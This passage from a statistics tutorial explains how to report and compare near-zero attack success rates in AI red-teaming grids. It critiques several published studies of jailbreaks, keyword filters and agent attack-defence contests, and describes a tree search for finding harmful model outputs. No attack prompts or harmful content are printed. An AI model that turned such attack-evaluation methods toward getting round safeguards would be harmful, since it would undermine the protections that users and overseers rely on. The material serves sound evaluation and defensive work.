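Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters, with successes in several of them, so an evaluator with a grid of near-zero rates can't rely on either for the cells that matter most. In the cell with two broken prompts, about 12% of the resamples contain neither, and the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 25%. The true rate can't be zero, because the attack has already succeeded, and the upper limit is well below the 31.7% given by the exact interval for 2/20. In the baseline cell, every resample is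 0/20, so the bootstrap interval has no width, and the clustered standard error is also zero.

### When both conditions use the same prompts

In the running example, each cell has its own prompts. Many evaluators instead send the same prompts to every model under every condition, which creates a different kind of dependence, between cells. Requests that the model tends to answer in the baseline will often succeed under attack too.

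*McNemar's exact test* uses this pairing when there is one response per prompt and condition. It excludes prompts on which both conditions gave the same result. If the attack makes no difference, each remaining prompt is equally likely to be a success for only the attack or only the baseline, so the p-value is the probability that flipping a fair coin once per remaining prompt would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

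Suppose the attack succeeds on 40 of 100 prompts and the baseline on 30 of the same 100. Both succeed on 28, which leaves 12 prompts where only the attack succeeds and 2 where only the baseline does. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.013 for this 12 to 2 split. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives about 0.18 for 40/100 against 30/100.

Pairing makes almost no difference when the baseline is zero. It helps by removing variation that the two conditions share, and an all-zero baseline has no variation. Every success under attack is then a prompt on which the conditions differ, so the paired test reduces to the coin calculation used earlier as a rough check on 6/100. Five successes give a p-value of 0.0625, compared with 0.059 from Fisher's test, and both tests need six successes for a p-value below 0.05.

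The gains from pairing can be large when rates are well above zero. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided version of McNemar's test to check whether making a model cheaper to run had reduced its accuracy. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1, a loss of only 0.79 percentage points had a p-value of 0.000017. They calculate that if two versions are each about 50% accurate and differ on about 10% of the questions, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. They also advise dropping examples on which the versions are unlikely to differ, which makes sense for such a comparison but would distort a success rate.

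Repeated responses are also more useful in paired comparisons. In an example from Wang with 164 programming problems and two models near 50% accuracy, a difference must reach 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. Averaging several answers to each problem lowers the paired threshold to between 2 and 4 points. There are still 164 observations, but each one is less noisy.

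McNemar's test can't use such averages, but a *sign-flip test* can. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts the baseline's success rate from the attack's, then calculates how often randomly reversing the signs of these differences would give an average at least as far from zero. Nadaf uses such tests with the prompt as the unit, even in experiments that collected 50 responses to each of eight questions. With only eight prompts, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008, however many responses there are. In the example with two broken prompts, the p-value is 0.5.

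Correcting for clustering while ignoring pairing can change the uncertainty in the wrong direction. *Who Gets Named* applies the design effect when comparing groups of prompts, such as those in different languages. But every model in the study answered the same prompts, so differences between prompts largely cancel out in comparisons between models. A standard design effect would have widened the uncertainty in those comparisons when it should have narrowed. The study instead compared models by shuffling the outcomes within each prompt.

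### Published results at two levels

In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), changing the unit from questions to rules raised the p-value for the comparison between the top two models from 0.154 to 0.507. The benchmark tests whether language models can diagnose faults in industrial equipment. All its questions were generated from 118 rules written by engineers, at about 45 questions per rule. The first p-value comes from a paired test on 5,180 questions, and the second from a paired test on the average accuracy for each of 116 rules. Part of the increase may come from weighting, since the second test counts every rule equally however many questions it has.

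Neither p-value is significant, but the choice of unit still affects what the paper concludes. One appendix resamples individual questions and describes the lead of Claude Opus 4.6 over the next two models as statistically distinguishable. Another tests by rule and concludes that the three models can't be statistically distinguished. The second conclusion is safer for anyone who cares about faults outside the 118 rules.

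The size of the correction looks wrong, though. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.90 within rules, a design effect of about 40, and an effective sample of about 130 questions. It also reports that a model's accuracy typically has a standard deviation of 0.222 across rules. For a model with 75% accuracy, the variance between rules is then about 0.05, out of a total variance of 0.19 for single answers, so the correlation should be about 0.25. That gives a design effect of about 12 and an effective sample of about 450. The 0.90 probably comes from comparing the spread of the rule averages with their sampling error, but the formula uses the variance of single answers. The rule-level test doesn't depend on this figure.

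In work on classifier training reported in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, Ahmadian (2026) saw accuracy scores rise steadily as a penalty in the selection rule increased, but couldn't distinguish the rise from noise after accounting for the grouping of results by random seed and selection mode.

The closest case to an attack grid is *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), which tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in words also refrain from carrying it out when they have tools, such as database access. Six models faced 42 scenarios, seven in each of six fields such as finance and law. Each scenario had two wordings, and each wording was run three times under every combination of three system prompts and three monitoring modes. For each model, *Mind the GAP* compared the system prompts by the share of runs without a forbidden tool call. Of these 18 comparisons, 16 were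 significant after correction for multiple testing.

They acknowledge that their test understates the standard errors because it ignores the correlation between the three runs of a configuration, which share a model and a scenario. As a check, they repeated the tests with one randomly chosen run per configuration, or about 84 runs for each model and system prompt. Across 100 random selections, 13 of the 16 comparisons stayed significant, including all six between the neutral prompt and one that stressed safety.

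Anyone with response-level data can repeat this check, since it needs no estimate of ρ. But it discards eight of every nine responses here, leaving 84 of roughly 756 per model and system prompt, so the three comparisons that lost significance may have done so only because the smaller sample had too little power. The figure of 756 comes from the results table. The methods section gives about 252, but the published p-values fit the larger number. For DeepSeek V3.2, a difference between 21% and 50% would have a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹ with 252 responses on each side, and the paper reports 7.5 × 10⁻³³.

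The check is also less strict than it sounds. With 84 responses on each side, DeepSeek's rise from 21% to 38% under the safety prompt has a p-value of about 0.016. That is significant at the 5% level but not at 0.0028, the corrected level in the main analysis, so the check seems to have used the uncorrected level. The figure of 84 also overcounts the independent scenarios, because the check keeps both wordings of every scenario and the seven scenarios in each field come from the same three families.

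All three system prompts ran on the same scenarios, and ignoring this pairing tends to cause the opposite error, making a test too cautious. The published rates don't show which error is larger. To find out, one could average each scenario's runs under each system prompt and apply a sign-flip test to the 42 differences. GPT-5.2's rise from 31% to 73% under the safety prompt would very likely remain statistically significant, but the smaller differences might not.

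## Reporting a single rate near zero

A cell with 0/100 has an observed success rate of 0%, but quite different true rates could have produced it. If an attack succeeds on 1% of requests, 100 independent trials contain no success 37% of the time. This probability falls to 13% at a true rate of 2% and about 5% at 3%. Reporting only "0%" hides this range. The calculations below assume independent trials and an error-free judge.

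### The highest rate that fits an empty cell

If each trial succeeds with probability p, all n trials fail with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows, so the evaluator can look for the rate at which an empty cell would be a 5% event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When none of 100 trials produces the event, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true rate is 2.95%, or 3.0% after rounding. If the true rate were above 3.0%, fewer than 5% of such experiments would produce no events.

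Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The rule goes back to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations. The rule always overestimates the exact bound, giving 10% instead of 9.5% with 30 trials and 30% instead of 26% with ten.

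Similar shortcuts work for a few successes. The 3 becomes 4.7 for one success, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three, so a cell with 3/100 has an upper bound of about 7.8% (the exact method gives 7.6%).

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the equation raises the upper limit for 0/100 from 3.0% to 3.6%. Both figures are correct, so a report has to state whether its limit is one-sided or two-sided.

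### Why the textbook interval breaks down

The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(rate × (1 − rate)/n). The standard error for 0/100 is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Clinical researchers have the same problem when a treatment causes no serious harm in a trial. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the common approximate methods can't be applied there, and that researchers often report no interval.

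The formula still fails with one success. For 1/100 it gives an interval of −0.95% to 2.95%, and the lower limit stays negative up to 3/100. It fails because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate. When chance makes that rate too low, the margin of error is also too small.

The bootstrap interval for 0/100 has zero width, like the one for the empty 20-prompt cell earlier, because there are no successes to resample. For 1/100, the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 3%, while the exact interval's upper limit is 5.4%.

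Three other intervals avoid the collapse. In the formulas, x is the number of successes, z is 1.96, and B(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a share q of its probability. (Beta distributions are a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, and any statistics package can compute B.)

- Wilson: (x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)
- Clopper-Pearson: B(0.025; x, n − x + 1) to B(0.975; x + 1, n − x)
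- Jeffreys: B(0.025; x + ½, n − x + ½) to B(0.975; x + ½, n − x + ½)

The lower limit of the last two is set at 0 when x = 0.

The *Wilson interval* contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p itself. The interval is approximate, so its coverage (how often it contains the true rate) is close to 95% on average but can be lower at particular rates.

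The *Clopper-Pearson interval* is the "exact" method used for all the intervals in the running example so far. It excludes a rate only if that rate would produce a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. Its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate and sample size, and usually higher.

The *Jeffreys interval* is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes what one believes about the rate before seeing data, and updates it with the results. If one accepts the prior, the interval contains the true rate with 95% probability, but its coverage at any particular rate is not guaranteed.

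| Successes in 100 | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 2.5% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.1% to 4.6% |
| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 0.9% to 7.8% |
| 6 | 1.3% to 10.7% | 2.8% to 12.5% | 2.2% to 12.6% | 2.5% to 11.9% |

The next table gives each method's coverage with 100 trials. The first rate was deliberately chosen to be unfavourable to Wilson, and the last to be unfavourable to Jeffreys.

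| True rate | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17% | 16% | 84% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 63% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| 2.6% | 92% | 95% | 98% | 91% |

Wilson's low figure comes from its lower limit. At a true rate of 0.17%, a single success gives a lower limit of 0.18%, so the attack looks slightly more effective than it is. Jeffreys' error is more dangerous because it makes the model look safer than it is. At a true rate of 2.6%, zero successes give an upper limit of 2.5%. Clopper-Pearson is the better default for a claim that a rate is low. At 0/100 its interval is slightly narrower than Wilson's, although statisticians often criticise it as too wide.

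Bayesian intervals also depend on the choice of neutral prior. Jeffreys' prior gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, raises the upper limit for 0/100 from 2.5% to 3.6% and the posterior mean from 0.5% to 1.0%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* treats such conflicts as a reason to put real information into the prior. An evaluator might use the attack's record against earlier versions of the model. That is sensible for an internal decision, but outside readers may not share the prior, so a published grid should also give an interval that doesn't need one.

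### Simulations with evaluation data

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods in simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent observations varies in an approximately bell-shaped way. The researchers drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials), for a total of 80,000. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each contained the true rate. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave nearly the same results.

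With 100 trials, the textbook 95% interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap's coverage was also too low, even with 10,000 resamples per dataset. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to their stated coverage at all four sizes, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. They don't name a sample size above which the textbook interval is safe, because that size depends on the data.

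The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, and only about one in a hundred of those rates is below 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the textbook interval covers the true rate only 63% of the time, as the table above shows. The additional tests used fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The textbook and Wilson methods treat successes and failures alike, so the 95% test also shows how they behave at 5%, but most cells in an attack grid may have lower rates than that. Wilson's good average result is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves at 0.17%.

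The uniform-prior interval should start at 0 when no attack succeeds. For 0/100, the published code gives 0.03% to 3.6%, because it cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end. A reader could take the nonzero lower limit as evidence that the attack sometimes works, even though it never succeeded in the test.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in groups. With few questions, neither the ordinary standard error nor the clustered one that Miller recommends gave correct coverage. Only a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate did. They again tested it mostly at moderate rates.

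Arawjo's simulations, published in September 2026, support the same conclusion for single rates. He tested twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, and also drew small samples from real benchmark results. Wilson and Jeffreys intervals did best on a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises those that miss the true rate. He chose Wilson for his software because he prefers a non-Bayesian method for consistency. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident in almost every setting, and he strongly advises against using them with fewer than 100 items.

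The two sets of simulations lead to different advice for comparing two models that answer the same questions, where each answer is a success or a failure. Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried had poor coverage in small samples, and recommend a Bayesian model of the pairs. Arawjo prefers an interval by Bonett and Price, which had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the Bayesian model, and ran much faster. Bowyer and colleagues' earlier paper doesn't discuss the Bonett and Price interval, so its results aren't evidence against that interval.

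Bowyer and colleagues say their methods do no worse than the textbook approach as the number of questions grows, but Arawjo found that the paired Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 questions. This is probably because the method draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, and fewer candidates fit well when there is more data.

The Bonett-Price interval is easy to calculate by hand. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the attack succeeds, and c the number on which only the baseline does. With

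p₁ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and p₂ = (c + 1)/(n + 2),

the interval for the difference in rates is

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/(n + 2)).

The added 1s keep the interval from shrinking to zero width when both cells are empty. With 100 prompts, it would then run from −2.7 to 2.7 percentage points. If the attack and the baseline in the running example had used the same 100 prompts, 6/100 against 0/100 would give an interval of 0.6 to 11.2 percentage points for the difference.

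Arawjo judged intervals by their coverage in the worst scenario as well as on average. He rejected a narrower interval because its coverage fell to 80% in one scenario, while Bonett-Price coverage never fell below 90%. This criterion suits attack grids better because most cells in a grid have similar, very low rates, so a method that fails at those rates will fail in many cells at once.

### Misreading an empty cell

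A rate of 0% does not show that the model is safe from the attack, though some readers will take it that way. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* responded to similar claims by surgeons about new operations, based on series with no deaths or even no complications. It pointed out that an event missing from one series can still happen in the next. If an attack's true success rate is 0.1%, an evaluator will see 0/100 in about 90% of experiments, but a million attempts on the deployed model will produce about 1,000 successes.

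Treating zero as the true rate is most harmful when someone uses it in a further calculation. *The First Positive* gives the example of screening for a medical condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, every positive result is correct, but if it gives one for every 13,000 healthy people tested, only 4.9% of positive results are correct.

Replacing the zero with its upper bound causes a different error. Suppose one model has 0/100 successes and another has 10/1,000. Their one-sided upper bounds are 3.0% and 1.7%, so the model with no successes appears to have the higher success rate, only because it had fewer trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such conservative estimates can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using the whole distribution of plausible rates in those decisions instead.

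Pooling can also give false reassurance. Suppose all 60 attack cells in the running example had a count of zero. The pooled result would be 0/6,000, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05%. This bound is valid for the average rate across the 60 configurations, but not for each configuration. If one configuration had a true rate of 3% and the other 59 had a rate of zero, the average would also be 0.05%. The only evidence about that configuration is its own 100 trials, which still give an upper bound of 3.0%.

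Even the 3.0% is too low if the evaluator wants all 60 bounds to be right together. Suppose every configuration had a true rate of 3%. About three of the 60 cells would then be empty by chance, and an evaluator who singled them out as the safest would publish three bounds that are all slightly too low. To keep the chance of any such error at 5%, the evaluator can divide the 5% among the 60 cells:

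(1 − p)^100 = 0.05/60, so p = 6.8%.

The claim that all 60 of these rates are below 6.8% is therefore as reliable as the claim that the rate for a single cell chosen in advance is below 3.0%.

A bound also applies only to what the evaluator sampled. If ten of the 100 requests concerned one topic, the result for that topic is 0/10, with an upper bound of 26%. If the 100 responses came from 20 prompts, five from each, counting by prompt gives 0/20 and an upper bound of 14%. No formula can extend the bound to a new attack, or to an attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal, because the sample included neither.

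Repeated attempts with the same attack are easier to account for. If the single-attempt success rate is at most 3.0%, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts at each request succeeds on at most 78% of requests. This limit is high because 100 single attempts provide little information about the success rate over 50 attempts per request.

### Lower bounds for very rare outputs

Until an event first appears in a sample, more sampling can lower the upper bound on its rate, but the lower bound stays at zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) presents a way to prove that a harmful output has a probability above zero without observing it in a sample.

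A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its possible answers to a prompt therefore form a tree, and the probability of each answer is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful answers would give the exact rate, but the tree is far too large to search completely. The sum over only some of the harmful answers is still a lower bound on that rate.

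The method searches for the harmful part of the tree in four steps:

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, and compare the model's internal activity on the two groups. The average difference gives a direction associated with harmful answers.
2. Expand the partial answer that scores highest on a combination of its probability and its match with that direction.
3. Check each new partial answer with a *safety oracle*, which is a classifier, a word list or a person. If the partial answer is already harmful, add its probability to the bound and stop expanding that branch.
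4. Spend half of the computing budget on this search, then use the rest to extend the most promising unfinished answers.

The search direction is a guess, but a bad guess only makes the bound smaller. The bound adds up known probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample, so it holds with certainty, whereas a 95% confidence interval holds in only 95% of repetitions.

In one experiment, a small version of Llama 3.2 was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful responses. The Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0% to 5.2%, which corresponds to a sample of about 70 responses. With the same budget, the tree search gave a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the rate of harmful responses. At that rate, ordinary sampling would need over two million responses on average to produce a harmful one.

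In practice, the search didn't narrow the range much. It only raises the lower bound, so the true rate could still be anywhere from four in ten million to one in twenty. For another model, Phi-4, some of the lower bounds were as small as 10⁻³⁴, and at the lowest temperature the bound remained zero. The harmful answers the search finds may be more useful than the numbers, since developers can use them in further training.

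The guarantee rests on several conditions:

- It covers one fixed prompt with fixed settings, so it says nothing about the rate over a pool of requests. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts.
- The evaluator needs the model's token probabilities and internal activity, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't have.
- The oracle's verdict defines what counts as harmful. In three of the four experiments, it was a list of three words or phrases, which would also flag a refusal that happened to contain one.
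- Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation must count as harmful too. A word list satisfies this automatically. A language model used as a judge might not, if it changes its verdict when the answer ends with a retraction.

Earlier methods for estimating the rate of rare outputs include sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and correcting for the difference. Nazeri and colleagues object that these methods give estimates without a guarantee. An estimate may still be more useful than a guaranteed lower bound several orders of magnitude below the true rate. An evaluator needs an upper bound to claim that a rate is low, and in these experiments the upper bound still came from ordinary sampling.

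## Comparing two low rates with Fisher's exact test

To find out whether the attack made any difference, the evaluator has to compare the cell with its baseline, because an upper bound on one cell can't show this. The usual large-sample method, the chi-squared test, becomes unreliable when successes are scarce. A common rule is to use it only if every *expected count* is at least 5. The expected counts are the numbers of successes and failures that each cell would have if the two cells had the same success rate. When comparing 0/100 with 5/100, the expected count is 2.5 successes in each cell, which is below the minimum of 5.

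*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) used Fisher's exact test for this reason when testing whether four language models stay careful about causal claims in practical settings. Many clinical researchers use it too. Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, searched the main US registry of clinical trials and found about 2,300 analyses that used Fisher's test, which was 25% to 30% of the analyses comparing two groups on a categorical outcome. The trials that used it had a median of 128 participants.

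### Building the test

For example, an attack cell might have 5 successes in 100 trials and its baseline 0 in 100. Fisher's test holds the total fixed at five successes and calculates the probability of each possible split between the two cells if the attack made no difference. C(a, b) below is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

1. Count the ways to place five successes among the 200 responses. There are C(200, 5) = 2,535,650,040.
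2. For each possible split, count the ways to put k successes in the attack cell and the other 5 − k in the baseline. There are C(100, k) × C(100, 5 − k).
3. Divide the second number by the first to get the probability of that split.
4. Add up the probabilities of the observed split and of every split that is no more likely.

For a total of T successes, steps 1 to 3 give the *hypergeometric formula*:

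P(k) = C(100, k) × C(100, T − k) / C(200, T).

The formula doesn't contain the success rate. If both cells share a rate p, each placement of five successes and 195 failures has probability p⁵(1 − p)¹⁹⁵, so all placements are equally likely whether p is 1% or 10%. The evaluator can therefore calculate an exact p-value without knowing or estimating p.

| Successes under attack | Successes in baseline | Number of ways | Probability |
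|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 75,287,520 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 1 | 392,122,500 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 2 | 800,415,000 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 3 | 800,415,000 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 4 | 392,122,500 | 0.155 |
| 0 | 5 | 75,287,520 | 0.030 |

The first row is the observed split, and only the last row is equally unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × C(100, 5)/C(200, 5) = 0.059. For 6/100 against 0/100, the same calculation gives 2 × C(100, 6)/C(200, 6) = 0.029.

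### The smallest attainable p-value

With equal cells, no split of T successes gives a lower p-value than having all of them on one side. That p-value is the *smallest attainable p-value* for the total:

| Total successes in two cells of 100 | Smallest attainable p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.059 |
| 6 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 0.007 |

If two cells of 100 trials each have five or fewer successes between them, a two-sided Fisher's exact test can't give a p-value below 0.05, however the successes are split. Running more trials helps only if it produces more successes, because as the cells grow, the smallest attainable p-value for a total of T successes approaches 2 × (1/2)^T. For five successes that limit is 0.0625, so 5/10,000 against 0/10,000 isn't significant either.

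A few successes in the baseline raise the number of successes the attack needs for a p-value below 0.05. If the baseline has one success in 100, the attack needs eight. With two in the baseline it needs ten, and with three it needs eleven.

With a larger baseline, fewer attack successes are needed for a significant result. If the baseline has 200 trials and the attack has 100, the attack accounts for a third of the responses, so three successes would all fall there by chance only 3.6% of the time. The most common version of the test then gives a p-value of 0.036 for 3/100 against 0/200.

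Readers can use the smallest attainable p-value to check a published grid. "No significant difference" is no evidence about a comparison that could not have reached significance. (Tarone's correction for multiple testing, which the next section covers, leaves such comparisons out of the count.)

### False positives and missed effects

Fisher's test keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% for every possible total number of events across the two cells. With 100 trials in each cell, the rate is zero when the total is five or less. When the total is six, the rate is 2.9%, because only the two most extreme splits (0 and 6, or 6 and 0) are significant. The overall false positive rate is an average of the rates for each total, most of which are far below 5%.

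If both true rates are 1%, the 200 responses contain five or fewer successes in 98% of experiments, and the test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 0.04% of the time. It remains conservative at somewhat higher rates. The last column shows the mid-p test, a less strict version described below.

| True rate in both cells | False positives, Fisher's test | False positives, mid-p test |
|---|---|---|
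| 1% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 3% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 3.6% |

So three was an upper limit on the expected number of false positives in 60 comparisons with useless attacks. If every configuration in the running example had a true rate of 1% with or without the attack, the expected number would be about 0.02.

The test's strictness makes it miss more real effects. In the running example, it had only a 38% chance of detecting a true rate of 5%. If five successes were enough for significance instead of six, that chance would be 56%, and the false positive rate would still be well below 5% at the low rates in the table.

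In theory, randomisation could raise the false positive rate of Fisher's test to the full 5% allowed. Among *unbiased* tests, those at least as likely to reject when the rates differ as when they don't, the most powerful is a version of Fisher's test that settles borderline cases with a random number. It would declare 5/100 against 0/100 significant 84% of the time. This version is unpopular because two researchers with the same data can reach different verdicts. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) gives the example of 1/6 against 7/9, where the one-sided version rejects at the 2.5% level with probability 70.3%, so two researchers would disagree 41.7% of the time.

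### A large p-value is not evidence of equal rates

If two configurations both score 0/100, there are no successes to split between them, so only one table is possible and the p-value is 1. The p-value would also be 1 for 0/3 against 0/3 or 0/10,000 against 0/10,000, so it doesn't show how similar the true rates are.

An interval for the difference does. Newcombe's method builds one from the Wilson interval of each cell. If the attack cell has the observed rate p₁ and the Wilson interval l₁ to u₁, and the baseline has p₂ and l₂ to u₂, the limits are

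lower = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²).

The 95% interval for the difference in rates is −3.7 to 3.7 percentage points when comparing 0/100 with 0/100, but −56 to 56 when comparing 0/3 with 0/3. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work, reports Newcombe intervals alongside its Fisher p-values, so readers can see which differences are compatible with the data.

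To claim that two rates are practically equal, an evaluator needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would not matter. The margin is best chosen before the experiment. The usual procedure runs two tests at the 5% level, one for whether the difference is above the lower margin and one for whether it is below the upper margin. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margins. When both rates are 0 out of 100, the 90% Newcombe interval is −2.6 to 2.6 percentage points, so the evaluator could claim that the rates are within three points of each other, but not within one.

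*Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (Maiorano, 2026) tested whether the safety training of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, blocks attacks once the keyword filter in front of it is removed. The control was a stand-in program with no defences. Both blocked 0% of attacks in all five categories, and the p-value was 1.00 in every main comparison. The paper calls the hypothesis that the model adds protection "refuted".

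The p-values can't support that word, but the paper has a better argument. The upper Wilson bound on the model's block rate is below 5% in every category, and Maiorano validly concludes from this that the data exclude a practically significant contribution above five percentage points.

The bounds treat paraphrases and repeated runs of the same 45 attacks as separate trials. For the smallest category, which has three attacks and about 90 trials, the paper gives an upper bound of 4%. If each attack counts as one trial, the result is 0/3 and the bound is 56%. The right figure depends on how similarly the model treats paraphrases of one attack, which can't be estimated when every count is zero.

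How refusals were measured also matters. An automated classifier counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a fixed phrase. When a language model judged the responses to another set of reworded attacks, block rates were 56% to 100%. Maiorano reports this in the abstract and limits the negative conclusion to the phrase-based measure, which is fair.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches in which two teams of AI agents each defended one machine and attacked the other team's identical machine. Of the 46 teams, 13 broke into the other team's machine and 25 patched at least one vulnerability in their own, a significant difference (p = 0.019). But only seven teams achieved what the paper calls complete defence, which meant patching the machine, keeping its services running and letting no attacker in. The difference between 13/46 and 7/46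 was not significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.21).

Balassone and colleagues correctly conclude that attackers showed no significant advantage over complete defence, but this doesn't support their further claim that the result indicates "near-parity". Their 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.6 points in the defenders' favour to 29.7 points in the attackers' favour, so an attacker advantage of 20 points would fit the data well. They say that their findings may not apply outside this kind of contest.

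### What "exact" covers

Statisticians use the word "exact" in at least four senses, according to Fay and Hunsberger. In the most useful one, the test's false positive rate never exceeds the stated level, though it may be lower. This guarantee holds only if the trials are independent.

In one category of Maiorano's second experiment, the language-model judge classified 0/5 responses to the original attack as blocked, and 5/5 responses to the reworded version. The p-value is 2/C(10, 5), or 0.008, and the paper marks it as significant. But the published totals imply that the category had only one attack, which Maiorano ran five times in each version. The p-value is therefore evidence only about two wordings of that attack, and can't show how the model treats the category as a whole.

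The same problem can occur even with extremely small p-values. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) compared how three language models respond to people in vulnerable situations, with about 100 responses from each model to each of three scenarios. Several comparisons have a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵⁹, the smallest possible for two groups of 100. It means that all 100 responses from one model received a certain rating and none from the other did. This is overwhelming evidence of a difference in that scenario, but it doesn't show that the models would differ in another, because all the responses come from one scenario. One other comparison has a p-value of 1.00 because two models always received the same rating, which likewise doesn't show that they would agree on a different scenario.

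When the two conditions share prompts, the evaluator can use McNemar's test instead of Fisher's. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), a study of whether models give age-appropriate answers to teenagers, used both tests. It ran a two-sided Fisher test for each of six models to compare 75 general requests with 43 different requests about topics such as substance use. It used McNemar's test to compare the same 75 general requests with and without an added suggestive word.

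Balassone and colleagues knew that their data were paired but chose Fisher's test, arguing that ignoring the pairing makes significance harder to reach. This is true when teams that succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the other. In their results table, eight teams both broke in and patched a vulnerability, five only broke in, and 17 only patched. McNemar's test on the 17 and the five gives a p-value of 0.017, slightly below the 0.019 from Fisher's test, so their argument holds for that comparison.

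It fails for complete defence. By definition, a break-in and a complete defence can't both happen on the same machine, so the paired outcomes are negatively correlated. Pairing them by machine leaves 13 machines where only the attack succeeded and seven where only the defence did. McNemar's p-value is then 0.26, higher than Fisher's 0.21. Neither is significant, so using Fisher's test doesn't change the paper's conclusion, but it isn't always the cautious choice for paired data.

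### One side or two

For 5/100 against 0/100, the two-sided p-value is 0.059. The one-sided p-value is 0.030, because it leaves out the possibility that all five successes fall in the baseline. An evaluator who switches to the one-sided test after seeing the two-sided result therefore gets a significant result from the same data. If they would also have switched when the difference went the other way, they are allowing a 5% false positive rate in each direction, or up to 10% in total.

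A one-sided test is legitimate if the evaluator commits to it beforehand and cares only about an increase. The evaluator then cannot count any decrease, however large, as a finding. This is a drawback when testing attacks, because an odd-looking prompt may well make a model more cautious and so cause a decrease.

"Two-sided" also has more than one meaning when the cells differ in size. The version described above, called the *Fisher-Irwin test*, adds up the probabilities of all splits no more likely than the observed one. Another version doubles the smaller one-sided p-value. With equal cells the two agree, because the splits are symmetric. *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables* (Lydersen, 2018) gives an example where they differ. After one type of heart operation 12 of 51 patients had severe nausea, and after other operations 5 of 8 did. Every split in the opposite direction is more likely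 than the observed one, so the Fisher-Irwin p-value equals the one-sided value of 0.037. Doubling gives 0.074.

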